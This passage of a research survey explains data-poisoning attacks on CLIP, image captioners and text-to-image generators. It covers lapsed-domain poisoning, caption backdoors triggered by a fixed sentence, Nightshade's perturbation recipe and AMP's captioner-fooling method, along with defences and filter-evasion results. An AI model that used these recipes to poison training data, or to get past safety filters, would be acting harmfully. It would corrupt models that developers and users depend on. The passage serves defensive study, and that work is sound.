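An attacker who buys lapsed domains cannot change the captions already on the list. Carlini and colleagues tested whether an attack can work within that limit. For each of ten ImageNet classes, they found 1,000 links on buyable domains whose captions contained the class name, such as "apple". The domains for all ten classes cost no more than $1,000. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced the 1,000 pictures for each class with copies of one unrelated picture. Each set of 1,000 was 0.00025% of the collection.

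They then trained an open version of CLIP on all the links, and it assigned the attacker's class to six of the ten chosen pictures. In the same training run, they also swapped in ten harmless pictures under captions that LAION's list marks as unsafe. They wanted Stable Diffusion's safety filter, which uses CLIP to compare pictures with a list of forbidden concepts, to reject these pictures. It rejected nine of the ten.

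This is the strongest evidence that laboratory attacks carry over to web-scale data, because the training set was real and the attacker's budget and powers were realistic. However, the researchers tested only one model, 20 targets and one dose of poisoned data. The attack also changes the model's answer for only a single known picture. The researchers didn't test whether an attacker who bought a share of the training set could plant a backdoor in a model of this size.

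### Poisoning the captions

People who post their own pictures can also write the captions. In *ToxicTextCLIP*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) observe that a caption usually describes more than one thing. "A boat on a trailer outside a supermarket" contains the word "boat", but most of the caption would lead a model to associate the picture with car parks. Their method removes a few words at a time to isolate the background in each caption, then ranks the captions by how well that background suits the class. Many classes have too few good captions, so a second network writes new ones, guided by the best existing captions and their pictures.

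In one experiment, CLIP models were trained on a million image-caption pairs from CC3M, with 24 target pictures and 35 poisoned captions for each. The attack succeeded on 23 of the 24 pictures, compared with 15 for an earlier method that reused existing captions. On a million pairs from YFCC, it succeeded on 22, compared with 16 for the earlier method.

Yao and colleagues also planted triggers in the text. They paired pictures of boats with captions about other things and added the sentence "Please return high-quality results." to the captions. Afterwards, 98.7% of image searches ending with that sentence returned a boat first. With randomly chosen captions and the same trigger, the figure was 64.4%, so the trigger alone produced much of the effect.

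This attacker has to get pictures and captions onto the web before someone compiles the list, and can't be sure the list will include them. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) argues that poisoning pictures is generally more practical than poisoning text at web scale, which fits the lapsed-domain route, where the attacker can replace pictures but not captions. A developer who uses a captioning model to rewrite all the captions would also discard the attacker's wording.

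Image-captioning models can be poisoned through their own training data. *Shadowcast* (2024) used subtly altered pictures with matching descriptions to make vision-language models misdescribe other pictures, for example by naming the wrong politician.

### Training CLIP on data that may be poisoned

Three training methods are meant to protect CLIP even when its training data contains poisoned samples. All three rely on the mismatch between a poisoned picture and its caption.

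RoCLIP, from *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), is a training method that separates pictures from poisoned captions. On every third pass through the data, it replaces each picture's own caption with the one that best matches the picture from a large, changing pool. A dog photograph posted with a caption about trucks will then usually get a caption about something else. In tests on a million pairs from CC3M, this lowered the success rate of targeted attacks from 93.75% to 12.5%, and that of a backdoor attack from 78% to 0%. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet also fell, from 9.6% with ordinary CLIP to 6.6%, a loss of almost a third, though the researchers describe RoCLIP's zero-shot accuracy as similar to CLIP's.

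*Better Safe than Sorry* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), by the same three researchers, introduces SafeCLIP, which sorts the pairs instead. SafeCLIP first trains the picture network and the text network separately, so that pictures of dogs are grouped together before captions can affect the grouping. After one cautious training pass over the pairs, it scores how well each picture matches its caption. Only pairs with high scores go into the ordinary contrastive training, and more pairs are added as training continues. The researchers report that this reduced the success rate of targeted attacks from 93.75% to 0%.

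Bansal and colleagues repair a poisoned model after training. Their method, CleanCLIP, fine-tunes the model on 100,000 clean picture-caption pairs with the usual contrastive loss and a second loss that pulls each picture towards an altered copy of itself and each caption towards a reworded copy. The second loss weakens the link between a trigger and a caption because it never compares pictures with text. Fine-tuning cut the success rate of a visible patch from 99.9% to 10.5% and lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

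They also planted a backdoor in the public CLIP model, which was trained on 400 million pairs, by fine-tuning it, and then tried the method on it. The backdoor's success rate fell from 94.6% to 17%. The method needs pairs known to be clean, though. Using the same combined loss on poisoned data from the start left three of four backdoors with success rates of 88% or more.

Yao and colleagues tested all three methods against their captions. These are the success rates for the 24 target pictures on CC3M:

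| Protection | Earlier caption attack | ToxicTextCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 95.8% |
| RoCLIP | 33.3% | 70.8% |
| CleanCLIP | 45.8% | 75.0% |
| SafeCLIP | 25.0% | 64.2% |

The new captions got past each defense more often than the old ones. But SafeCLIP also let through a quarter of the earlier attacks, although its inventors reported 0% in their tests. Some of the gap therefore probably comes from differences in the experiments, such as the number of passes over the data, rather than from better captions. With 24 targets, each success raises the success rate by about four percentage points. None of these tests involved training a protected model from scratch on hundreds of millions of pairs.

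### Has anyone done it?

To check whether anyone had already used lapsed domains to poison a collection, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands since the collection's release and now served different pictures. Among CC3M domains with more than ten pictures, they found one clear match. Its new owner, a speculator, returned an advertisement in place of every picture. Anyone who downloaded CC3M at that time got the advertisement with the old captions, but nobody seems to have intended that.

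By August 2022, about 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M had at least one changed picture. The researchers inspected a few thousand of these domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found none that looked malicious. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale training set. But their search covered only one route of attack and would have missed mislabelled pictures already on the web when the list was compiled.

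In the closest documented case involving pictures, a group of people coordinated to post images of wheeled ovens tagged as baby strollers, and the captions reached a large company's systems. But they were targeting a search engine, and accounts of the case don't show that a trained image model changed its behaviour. Artists also openly post altered pictures to interfere with image generators.

There is no well-documented case of an outsider poisoning a deployed image model through lapsed domains, timed edits or false captions. Such an attack would be hard to spot, because a targeted attack barely affects overall accuracy and outsiders can't inspect the training data of most commercial models.

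## How can poisoned pictures change what an image generator draws?

Poisoning a classifier or CLIP changes how the model interprets a picture it is given. A text-to-image model draws its own pictures instead of separating them into classes, so even a minority of wrong pictures in its training data can show up in its output. If a tenth of the pictures captioned "dog" show cats, a classifier can still label every dog correctly, but a generator that had learned the data perfectly would draw a cat for about one "dog" prompt in ten.

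The mathematics of noise removal gives the same answer. Suppose a share $q$ of the pictures with caption $c$ are poison. The best possible estimate of the noise in a noisy picture $x_t$ is then a weighted average:

$$\epsilon^\star(x_t,c)=(1-w)\,\epsilon_{\text{clean}}+w\,\epsilon_{\text{poison}},\qquad w=\frac{q\,p_{\text{poison}}(x_t)}{(1-q)\,p_{\text{clean}}(x_t)+q\,p_{\text{poison}}(x_t)}$$

$\epsilon_{\text{clean}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{poison}}$ are the best estimates for pictures known to be clean or poisoned, and $p_{\text{clean}}$ and $p_{\text{poison}}$ measure how likely each group is to produce this noisy picture. The weight $w$ is the probability that the picture came from the poisoned group. Drawing starts from pure noise, which fits both groups equally well, so $w$ starts at $q$. As shapes emerge, $w$ moves towards 0 or 1, and the picture turns into a dog or a cat. Over many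 drawings, a share $q$ are cats.

Real generators can go wrong much more often than that, as Shan and colleagues found when they poisoned four of them.

### How few pictures each word has

A training set may contain hundreds of millions of pictures, but any one word appears in the captions of only a small fraction of them. Shan and colleagues call this concept sparsity. They counted the nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, the collection of 600 million pairs, and found that more than 92% of the nouns each appeared with fewer than 240,000 pictures, or 0.04% of the total. An attacker who wants to spoil what a generator draws for "dragon" therefore mainly has to outweigh the pictures captioned with that word.

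Captions with related words also teach a model what a dragon looks like. To include them, the researchers converted every noun into a list of numbers with CLIP's text network and treated two nouns as related if their lists were about as close as those of synonyms. By this wider count, more than 92% of nouns still had less than 0.2% of the pictures each. These are some of the words that people often use in prompts:

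| Word | Captions with the word | Captions with it or a related word |
|---|---|---|
| portrait | 0.17% | 3.28% |
| dragon | 0.049% | 0.104% |
| sculpture | 0.032% | 0.98% |
| anime | 0.027% | 0.036% |
| alien | 0.0087% | 0.012% |

Even these small shares amount to many pictures. Shan and colleagues say a typical concept has thousands. "Alien", the rarest of the ten popular words they list, accounts for 0.0087% of 600 million pictures, or about 52,000.

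### Cats captioned "dog"

The researchers' simplest attack, called dirty-label, pairs pictures with the wrong captions, such as cat pictures with captions about dogs. They made sure that the captions didn't mention cats and the pictures didn't show dogs, and built similar sets for 121 concepts, including 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles.

For a model trained from scratch on a million image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions, doubling the number of poisoned samples per concept from 500 to 1,000 raised the attack's success rate from 77% to 92% when CLIP classified the images, and from 82% to 98% when people rated them.

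They then tried it on three finished models, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, by continuing their training on 100,000 random pairs from LAION plus the poison samples. Developers often update models this way because training from scratch is expensive. The finished models had already learned each concept from an average of 986,000 related pictures, yet 750 poison samples gave a success rate of 85%, and 1,000 gave more than 90%.

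Art styles were easier to spoil than objects. Shan and colleagues think this is because a style fills the whole picture, while an object takes up only part of it. Rarer concepts were also easier to spoil. In a test of 15 objects, the number of pictures whose captions used the object's name or a related word predicted success well, but the number using the name alone predicted it only weakly.

### Why so many pictures fail

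The model trained from scratch had an average of 2,260 clean pictures related to each concept. When 500 poison samples were added, they made up about 18% of the concept's pictures, and 77–82% of the model's drawings were wrong. With 1,000 samples, the poisoned share was about 31%, and 92–98% of the drawings were wrong. If the model had simply reproduced the mixture, the share of wrong drawings would have matched the share of poisoned pictures.

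Shan and colleagues attribute this to the variety of ordinary pictures, whose gradients partly cancel out, while those of the poison samples add up. They used this idea to design their stronger attack, whose success supports the explanation, but only indirectly.

How the pictures are counted may also explain part of the gap. The 2,260 clean pictures include those captioned with related words such as "puppy", whereas every poison caption contains the attacked word. In LAION-Aesthetic, about half of the captions related to "dragon" contain that word, but only about 3% of those related to "sculpture" contain "sculpture". If half of the 2,260 clean captions contained the attacked word, poison would make up 31% of the captions with that word instead of 18%. Counting can't explain the whole gap, because the test of 15 objects suggests that related captions do protect a concept.

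Another likely reason is how success was defined, since both CLIP's test and the human ratings can count a drawing as a success whether it shows a ruined dog or a cat. The 77% is therefore not the share of drawings that showed the substitute concept, and the formula above predicts only that share.

*From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* (2023) also studied diffusion models poisoned only through their training data, as in BadNets. Its main findings include "trigger amplification", in which the trigger appears in a larger share of the generated images than of the training images.

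For the updated models, the mixture comes much closer to explaining the result. The 986,000 earlier pictures shaped the parameters at the start of the update, but they were not in the update set, so they added nothing to its gradients. If the update set had the same proportions as LAION-Aesthetic, it would have contained about

$$\frac{986{,}000}{600{,}000{,}000}\times 100{,}000\approx 164$$

clean pictures related to an average concept. In that case, 750 poison samples would be 82% of the concept's pictures in the update, close to the success rate of 85%. This is a rough estimate, because the researchers drew the update set from a broader LAION collection. But it suggests that the poison in these tests competed with a few hundred pictures and a well-trained starting point, not with a million pictures.

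### How Nightshade makes a poison sample

Cat pictures captioned "dog" are easy to catch, because software can check whether a caption fits its picture. Nightshade, the stronger attack, needs fewer samples and uses clean-label ones, such as pictures that still look like dogs and have captions about dogs. The attacker makes these samples in three steps, using a copy of an open text-to-image model as a surrogate and a set of ordinary picture-caption pairs.

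1. **Choose the captions.** The attacker uses the surrogate's text encoder, the part that converts text into numbers, to find the 5,000 captions closest in meaning to "dog", then picks some of them at random. A caption such as "a dog beside a red car at the beach" would spend part of its influence on cars and beaches. The random choice keeps a defender from repeating the selection and finding the same captions.

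2. **Generate the pictures to imitate.** The attacker prompts the surrogate for "a photo of a cat" many times. The resulting pictures, called anchor images, show cats in the form the model already considers typical. They resemble one another more than photographs from the web do, so their gradients should conflict less.

3. **Alter the real pictures.** The attacker takes the dog photograph that belongs to each chosen caption and changes its pixels until the surrogate's features for it resemble those of an anchor image.

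The third step minimises

$$\lVert F(x+\delta)-F(x^a)\rVert^2+\alpha\,\max\big(\text{LPIPS}(\delta)-p,\;0\big)$$

where $x$ is the dog photograph, $\delta$ is the perturbation, $x^a$ is the anchor image and $F$ is the surrogate's image feature extractor. LPIPS is a measure of how different two pictures look to people, estimated by a neural network. The second term is zero as long as the perturbation stays under the limit $p$, here 0.07. Beyond that limit, it adds a penalty with weight $\alpha$. Each picture takes 500 optimisation steps, or about 94 seconds on one graphics processor.

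Most current generators train on a compressed version of each picture instead of its pixels. If an attacker alters a dog picture so that its compressed version resembles that of a cat picture, the generator learns almost what it would have learned from a cat picture captioned "dog". The attacker optimises the picture in nearly the same way as in feature collision, but for the opposite purpose. In feature collision, an altered frog picture makes the classifier label one particular airplane picture as a frog, while here the altered dog picture teaches the generator to associate the word "dog" with the look of a cat.

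The perturbation hides the attack but doesn't reduce the number of poisoned samples it needs. When Shan and colleagues adapted Glaze, their earlier tool for disguising an artist's style, to attack concepts in this way, it took 800 samples to succeed, about as many as plain mislabelling. They therefore attribute the full attack's smaller sample requirement to the careful choice of captions and anchor images.

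### Results with 50 to 300 samples

Across the four models, 50 Nightshade samples gave a success rate of 70% to 80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. In one test on Stable Diffusion XL, the success rate was 85% with 100 samples and 97% with 300. Even with fewer samples, some drawings that still counted as the right concept had faults, such as a dog with six legs. Survey participants rated only 40% of these drawings as usable after 25 poison samples and 20% after 50.

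In these tests, the attacker computed the samples on a clean copy of the very model that the developer went on to train. The researchers also had the attacker use a different model. These are the success rates by CLIP with 200 samples:

| Attacker's surrogate | Trained from scratch | Stable Diffusion 2 | Stable Diffusion XL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
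| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

Nightshade's success rate fell by at most 24 percentage points when the attacker guessed the wrong model. The drop was smallest for samples made with Stable Diffusion XL, probably because a better model extracts more general features. Nightshade transferred much better than feature collision did against unfamiliar classifiers, but its goal is also broader, since it only has to make the generator draw the wrong thing for a word, while an attack on a classifier has to move one picture across a boundary.

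The attack also worked on more elaborate prompts. On Stable Diffusion XL with 200 poisoned samples, the success rate was 89% to 91% for prompts such as "a dog in the style of Van Gogh" or "back view of a dog", and it stayed above 80% for prompts of more than 30 words. The effects of two attacks on the same model could also combine. After Shan and colleagues trained the model to draw cats for "dog" and impressionism for "fantasy art", a prompt with both phrases produced an impressionist cat.

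### Damage to related words

A user might try to avoid a spoiled word by typing "puppy" instead of "dog". This doesn't help much, because the text encoder gives the two words similar lists of numbers, and training that changes the model's response to one also changes its response to the other. Shan and colleagues measured this on Stable Diffusion XL by grouping other concepts by their distance from the poisoned one in the text encoder's feature space:

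| Distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts in the group | 100 samples | 200 samples | 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

The last row shows no sign of damage, since unpoisoned models also fail CLIP's test up to 8% of the time. The attack therefore affected about 70 neighbouring concepts to some degree and did not affect the other 1,900 or so. When the attacker also used captions about neighbouring concepts, the success rate in the group at distance 3 to 6 rose from 79% to 90% with 200 samples.

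The poisoning also spread through associations that the distance doesn't capture. After the researchers poisoned an art style with 200 samples, prompts that named only an artist known for that style, such as "a painting by Picasso" for cubism, failed at least 91% of the time.

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with a different attack. In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on between 5 and 50 copies and variants of a hateful meme, all captioned "a photo of a cat". For each of the four memes they tried, training on 20 pictures made the model draw something close to the meme when asked for a cat. But prompts for dogs, airplanes and trucks also produced pictures that resembled the meme. The resemblance was stronger for words whose pictures from the unpoisoned model were more similar to its pictures of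 cats.

This damage spread much further than Nightshade's, probably because the attacker in Wu and colleagues' study controlled the fine-tuning and used no clean pictures. When the researchers added one correctly captioned dog picture to the 20 poison samples, the model drew normal dogs, airplanes and trucks again, while "cat" still produced the meme. A few clean pictures seem enough to keep the damage close to the attacked word, and any update on web data contains many thousands of them.

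### Does further training remove it?

An attacker may stop posting poison while the developer keeps updating the model. Shan and colleagues poisoned a copy of Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples, then trained it on 200,000 additional clean pairs. The attack's success rate fell only to 84%. By the earlier estimate, 200,000 random pairs would include only about 330 pictures related to an average concept, fewer than the poison samples, so this was a mild test of whether clean training can undo the attack. Clean pictures chosen to repair the poisoned concept might work better.

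Newer generators also go through a training stage that the models in these tests did not. After learning from picture-caption pairs, they draw pictures and adjust their parameters to favour the kinds that people prefer, which is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Duan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Illusion*, surveyed 14 popular generators and found that every one released since August 2025 with a public technical report uses it. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 to draw Donald Trump for prompts about a joker. Clean feedback training on a range of joker prompts then steadily weakened the poison's effect.

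That training focused on the poisoned word, and a developer who doesn't know about the attack would have no reason to do this. Attackers can also target the extra stage itself. Duan and colleagues' main result is that poisoned preference data can plant unwanted content too.

### The inventors' tests of filters

Shan and colleagues also tested whether filters could detect their own poisoned samples, using 300 for each attacked concept. They set three of the filters so that each would wrongly reject 10% of clean image-text pairs.

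Checking whether the caption fits the picture caught 89% of the plainly mislabelled samples but only 47% of the Nightshade samples. Discarding the caught samples lowered Nightshade's success rate by less than 4%. The researchers suggest that alignment models such as CLIP, which do this check, capture a picture's general content, while a generator's feature extractor captures finer detail. A perturbation that fools the generator would therefore hardly affect CLIP. They acknowledge that a developer could build an alignment model that reacts to the perturbations.

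Discarding image-caption pairs with an unusually high training loss caught 47% of the Nightshade samples. At that rate, 159 of 300 poisoned samples would remain, more than enough for the attack to work. Looking for unusual gradients caught less than 32%. Ordinary web data contains so many odd pictures and bad captions that poison doesn't stand out.

All three filters would also discard many clean pairs. In an update set of 100,000 clean pairs with one attacked concept, a filter that wrongly rejects 10% of clean pairs discards about 10,000 of them. At a detection rate of 47%, it removes only 141 poison samples.

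The researchers also considered counting how often each concept appears and looking for sudden increases. In two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION, the counts for more than 19% of concepts differed by over 30%. In the set for the model trained from scratch, 300 poison samples raised the count by less than 30% for most concepts, so they would be hard to notice. In the smaller update sets, however, if an average concept has about 164 clean pictures, 300 poison samples would nearly triple its count. A developer who compared the count with earlier data might well notice, unless the concept had become popular for some other reason.

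Replacing all the captions with new ones from BLIP, an older captioning model, lowered the attack's success rate by less than 6%, because BLIP often described the altered pictures with the attacked word or a related one. Newer captioning models may behave differently.

### Would 100 pictures be enough for a whole training set?

The claim that fewer than 100 pictures can corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL draws for a word comes from tests that updated the already trained model with 100,000 clean pairs. (An appendix to the Nightshade paper gives the number of clean pairs as 50,000.) At the proportions estimated above, 100 poison samples would be more than a third of the concept's pictures in such an update. The tests are realistic, since many companies do update finished models, but they are little help in estimating how many samples it would take to poison the original training.

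The model trained from scratch gives a better idea of that. Shan and colleagues added more and more clean pictures related to a concept and measured how many Nightshade samples it took to reach a success rate above 90%. The number grew in proportion to the clean pictures, and averaged 2% of them. If the same rule held for the 986,000 pictures per concept in the data behind the larger models, an attacker would need

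$$0.02\times 986{,}000\approx 20{,}000$$

samples for one average concept. This is an extrapolation to about 400 times as many clean pictures as the 2,260 that the model trained from scratch had for an average concept, and no experiment has confirmed it. The 2% may also be too low. For 2,260 clean pictures it gives 45 samples, but 50 samples typically produced a success rate of 70% to 80%, not 90%.

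The number would vary widely by word. By the same rule, "alien" would take about 1,400 samples in LAION-Aesthetic, and "portrait" almost 400,000. One person could make 1,400 altered pictures in less than two days on a single graphics processor, although getting them all into a training set would be harder. In their test of lapsed domains, Carlini and colleagues found 1,000 suitable links that an attacker could buy for each of ten subjects. That might be enough for a rare concept, but it is far short of 20,000.

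Even so, 20,000 samples would be only about 0.003% of 600 million pairs. Concept sparsity therefore still helps the attacker greatly at web scale, but a single artist could no longer post enough pictures.

### Spoiling the whole model

The most dramatic result concerns prompts that nobody attacked. Shan and colleagues chose concepts at random, added 100 Nightshade samples for each, and had the trained model draw pictures for 20,000 general prompts. They scored how well the pictures fitted their prompts with CLIP, and how far the pictures differed overall from real ones with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. The poison shares in this table assume 100,000 clean pairs for the update and a million for the model trained from scratch:

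| Concepts attacked | Stable Diffusion XL: poison share | CLIP score | FID | From scratch: poison share | CLIP score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 | 0% | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.27 | 28.5 | 1% | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| 250 | 20% | 0.24 | 39.6 | 2.4% | 0.27 | 29.3 |
| 500 | 33% | 0.21 | 47.4 | 4.8% | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| 1,000 | – | – | – | 9% | 0.22 | 44.2 |

With 250 concepts poisoned, Stable Diffusion XL did worse than an image generator from 2017. With 500 or more, it produced something close to random noise, even for simple prompts such as "a painting" or "a seashell". For comparison, random noise has a CLIP score of 0.20 (higher is better) and an FID of 49.4 (lower is better).

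The attack on 250 concepts used 25,000 poison samples. That is a fifth of all the pairs in the update, or a third if the clean set had 50,000 pairs, and most developers would notice the result. The model trained from scratch is more worrying, because less than 5% poison did comparable damage. But if damage depends on the share of poison in the training set, the same damage to a model trained on 600 million pairs would take about 30 million poison samples.

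Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), from the same group, later tried to explain the collapse in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They argue that each additional conflict between captions and pictures makes it harder for the model to match text to images. When this becomes too hard, the model starts to connect meaningful prompts, including ones that were never attacked, with meaningless visual features. *Awakening the Hydra* (2026) builds on this account to look for ways to prevent the collapse, which it treats as an obstacle for attackers who want to plant many backdoors in one model without ruining its other pictures.

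### Independent tests

No independent group seems to have repeated the main Nightshade experiments with the same doses and a large clean update set. Duan and colleagues came closest when they compared Nightshade with their own attack on Stable Diffusion XL and the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5. They wanted to add something to a picture instead of replacing its subject, for example to make the model draw strawberries whenever someone asked for fruit. They used a majority vote of three vision-language models to determine whether the unwanted content was there.

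| Prompt and unwanted content | XL, clean | XL, Nightshade | 3.5, clean | 3.5, Nightshade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit: strawberries | 9% | 91% | 6% | 94% |
| Traffic accident: blood | 3% | 44% | 5% | 84% |
| CEO: bald | 5% | 75% | 9% | 67% |
| Cat: anime style | 4% | 50% | 0% | 52% |

Across all six goals, Nightshade's success rate ranged from 44% to 91% on Stable Diffusion XL and from 52% to 94% on Stable Diffusion 3.5. The method therefore also works when other researchers use it and on a generator with a newer design, though less reliably than in the original tests. Changing one detail of a picture may be harder or easier than changing its subject, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the original ones.

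The comparison also provides little evidence about small numbers of poison samples. Duan and colleagues report using 768, at a poisoning rate of 2%, in their fine-tuning runs with directly poisoned pictures. That is several times the 100 samples in Nightshade's best-known result. The evidence for the 100-sample figure, and for the 2% rule, still comes from the group that invented the attack.

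## Does poisoning still work when an AI model writes the captions?

Captions from web pages often describe the pictures beside them poorly. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generators, describes these captions as short, noisy and more about context than about what the picture shows. Many developers therefore replace them with captions from a captioner, a vision-language model that writes descriptions of pictures.

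OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released in 2023, was an early example of a model trained on AI-written captions. In 2025, researchers from the group behind Nightshade checked the documentation of 13 text-to-image models. For three of them, the documentation had no information about captions. Among the rest, every model since DALL-E 3 used a vision-language model to write captions.

Later datasets and generators also use captions written by AI models. *GPIC* (2026) describes a collection of 100 million pictures, all captioned by one small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, in about 1,500 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 processors. A larger version of that model wrote captions for JoyAI-Image, a 2026 generator. Tencent and Alibaba built their own captioning systems for HunyuanImage 3.0 and Z-Image. These are all open models or collections. Leading commercial generators such as Nano Banana Pro, which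 *Z-Image* (2025) calls "black boxes", may use different captioning methods.

Replacing the original captions stops the simplest attack, which pairs a picture with a false caption. If someone posts a cat picture with the caption "dog", the captioner will normally write "cat", and the generator trains on a correct pair. The captioner would also correct the mismatches that Carlini and colleagues created by replacing pictures whose LAION-400M captions were about apples.

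### Where web text survives

Some developers keep part of the original text because captioners don't recognise everything. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes a training set split into web captions, machine captions and a combination of the two. The web captions supply names of plants and cartoon characters that the captioner may not know. Two models similar to CLIP remove web captions that don't match their pictures, but a false name for an obscure plant could be hard for them to detect. Rare concepts also take fewer poisoned samples to corrupt.

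Other pipelines give the captioner information about each picture. Z-Image does this so that its captioner can name people, landmarks and events correctly. *Pristine Models* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to caption ImageNet pictures. The prompt included each picture's class label, with instructions to use the label for the main subject and not to contradict obvious details. A false label might therefore end up in the caption unless the picture clearly contradicted it, though this is speculation.

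*HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes an additional check. Separate programs read any text in the picture and identify named entities such as characters, landmarks and brands. The pipeline compares their output with the caption and discards the image-caption pair if the two disagree. This should make false names harder to plant, but it probably protects ordinary subjects such as cats less.

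### Fooling the captioner

An attacker who can't write the captions can still try to mislead the model that does. The researchers who surveyed the 13 models called their attack adversarial mislabelling poison (AMP), which alters a picture so that the captioner describes something else.

A captioner has two main parts. An image network turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a language model writes a caption from them. Suppose the attacker wants a generator to draw statues when people ask for cats. The attacker takes a photograph of a statue, $x_s$, and a photograph of a cat, $x_c$, and solves

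$$\min_{\delta}\;\text{Dist}\big(\phi(x_s+\delta),\,\phi(x_c)\big)\quad\text{with}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty<\epsilon$$

Here $\phi$ is the captioner's image network, $\delta$ is the perturbation and Dist measures the distance between two lists of numbers. The limit $\epsilon$ was normally 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

The altered photograph still looks like a picture of a statue, and the attacker can post it with an accurate caption. The developer downloads the photograph and discards the caption. The captioner's language model receives numbers close to those for the cat photograph, so it describes a cat. The generator then trains on a picture of a statue captioned as a cat, and with enough such pairs it draws statues for the prompt "cat".

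The final image-caption pair is the same as in a dirty-label attack, but the attacker did not write the false caption. Nightshade leaves the caption true and targets the generator instead of the captioner.

### From false captions to wrong drawings

AMP's inventors tested the attack on three open captioners, LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM, using 25 pairs of concepts from each of two picture collections. In the statue example, an attack succeeded only if the caption mentioned a cat, didn't mention a statue, and matched the cat photograph better than the statue photograph according to CLIP. The success rate was 71% to 73% on LAION-Aesthetics and 89% to 93% on Photo-Concept-Bucket, a collection of detailed photographs. The researchers suggest that perturbations are harder to hide in LAION's many pictures with plain backgrounds.

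Changing the captioner's prompt made little difference. With five prompts, ranging from a request for 20 words or less to one for the most detailed caption possible, the false captions fitted the cat photograph almost as well as its real captions did. This makes sense because the perturbation changes the image features that the language model receives, whatever the prompt.

The researchers then trained generators on the mislabelled pictures. They measured success with the same kind of CLIP test as in the Nightshade experiments. In the table, the comparison attack uses unaltered pictures with false captions:

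| Generator | Training | Poison samples per concept | AMP | Plain false captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Fine-tuned | 125 | 95% | 85% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Fine-tuned | 125 | 94% | 93% |
| FLUX | Fine-tuned | 125 | 99% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | From scratch | 500 | 97% | – |

AMP's inventors say their poison is more potent than plain false captions, but the advantage is clear only on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with hardly any difference on the two larger models. Each success rate is based on only ten generated images for each of 25 concepts. The perturbed pictures produce a higher training loss, which the inventors think makes the model change more at each step.

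Smaller doses also worked on Stable Diffusion 2.1. The success rate was 58% with 25 poison samples per concept and 82% with 50, compared with 9% for an unpoisoned model.

These small numbers hide a large share of poison. The fine-tuning set had 12,500 pairs, and the attack covered 25 concepts:

$$\frac{25\times125}{12{,}500}=25\%$$

Only 9,375 clean pairs remained. The attacked concepts were all among the 100 most common in the collection. Even if every clean picture had shown one of those 100 concepts, they would have averaged only 94 clean pictures each, fewer than the 125 poison samples.

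The model trained from scratch is a better test, because poison made up only about 2.5% of its 500,000 pairs. Poison could still have been a large share of each concept's pictures. The word "dog" appears in about 0.1% of LAION-Aesthetic's captions. At that rate, the training set would have about 500 dog pictures, as many as the poison samples for one concept. HunyuanImage 3.0 was trained on nearly 5 billion pictures, so the experiments don't show that a few hundred altered pictures would spoil a common word in a model trained on that many.

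The attacker also has to post more pictures than these doses contain, because the researchers used only pictures that the captioner had mislabelled for the fine-tuning tests. At a mislabelling rate of 72%, an attacker would need about 174 altered pictures to get 125 false captions, assuming the developer collected them all.

### When the attacker doesn't have the captioner

The basic attack requires a copy of the captioner. Pictures altered to fool one captioner fooled another less than 1% of the time. But many developers use open captioners, which anyone can download, partly to save money. *GPIC* cites the high price of closed models as the reason for choosing an open one. An attacker who guesses the right captioner can use the same altered pictures against every collection captioned with it.

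For cases where the attacker doesn't know which captioner will be used, researchers computed AMP's perturbation on eight public image networks at once, all versions of CLIP or close relatives. This raised the success rate to 73% on LLaVA and 81% on BLIP-3, but only 19% on CogVLM. They attribute the low figure to CogVLM's newer image network, which was trained differently from the others. They did not test the Qwen captioners used in recent pipelines, and attacks computed on other networks could be equally weak against those.

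The same method made Microsoft's commercial captioner mislabel 42% of the altered pictures and Google's mislabel 45%. When the researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the mislabeled pictures, it failed to draw the poisoned concepts correctly in 82% of images with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's.

An attacker can use these services to check which pictures work before posting them. The researchers allowed five queries per picture, and the services charged $0.60 and $1.50 per 1,000 captions. At those prices, finding 125 successful pictures would cost about $1 with Microsoft's captioner and $2 with Google's. Microsoft told the researchers that the work had no security impact.

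### Cleaning the picture before captioning it

A developer can blur or compress a copy of each picture, give the copy to the captioner, and pair the resulting caption with the original picture. This may destroy the perturbation in the copy without making the training pictures worse.

The researchers tested this with CogVLM and Stable Diffusion 2.1 on the four concept pairs that were easiest to attack. They also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows about the defence and prepares for it. It computes the perturbation through a simulation of JPEG compression, a common way to shrink image files, and makes the altered picture match the false caption according to CLIP.

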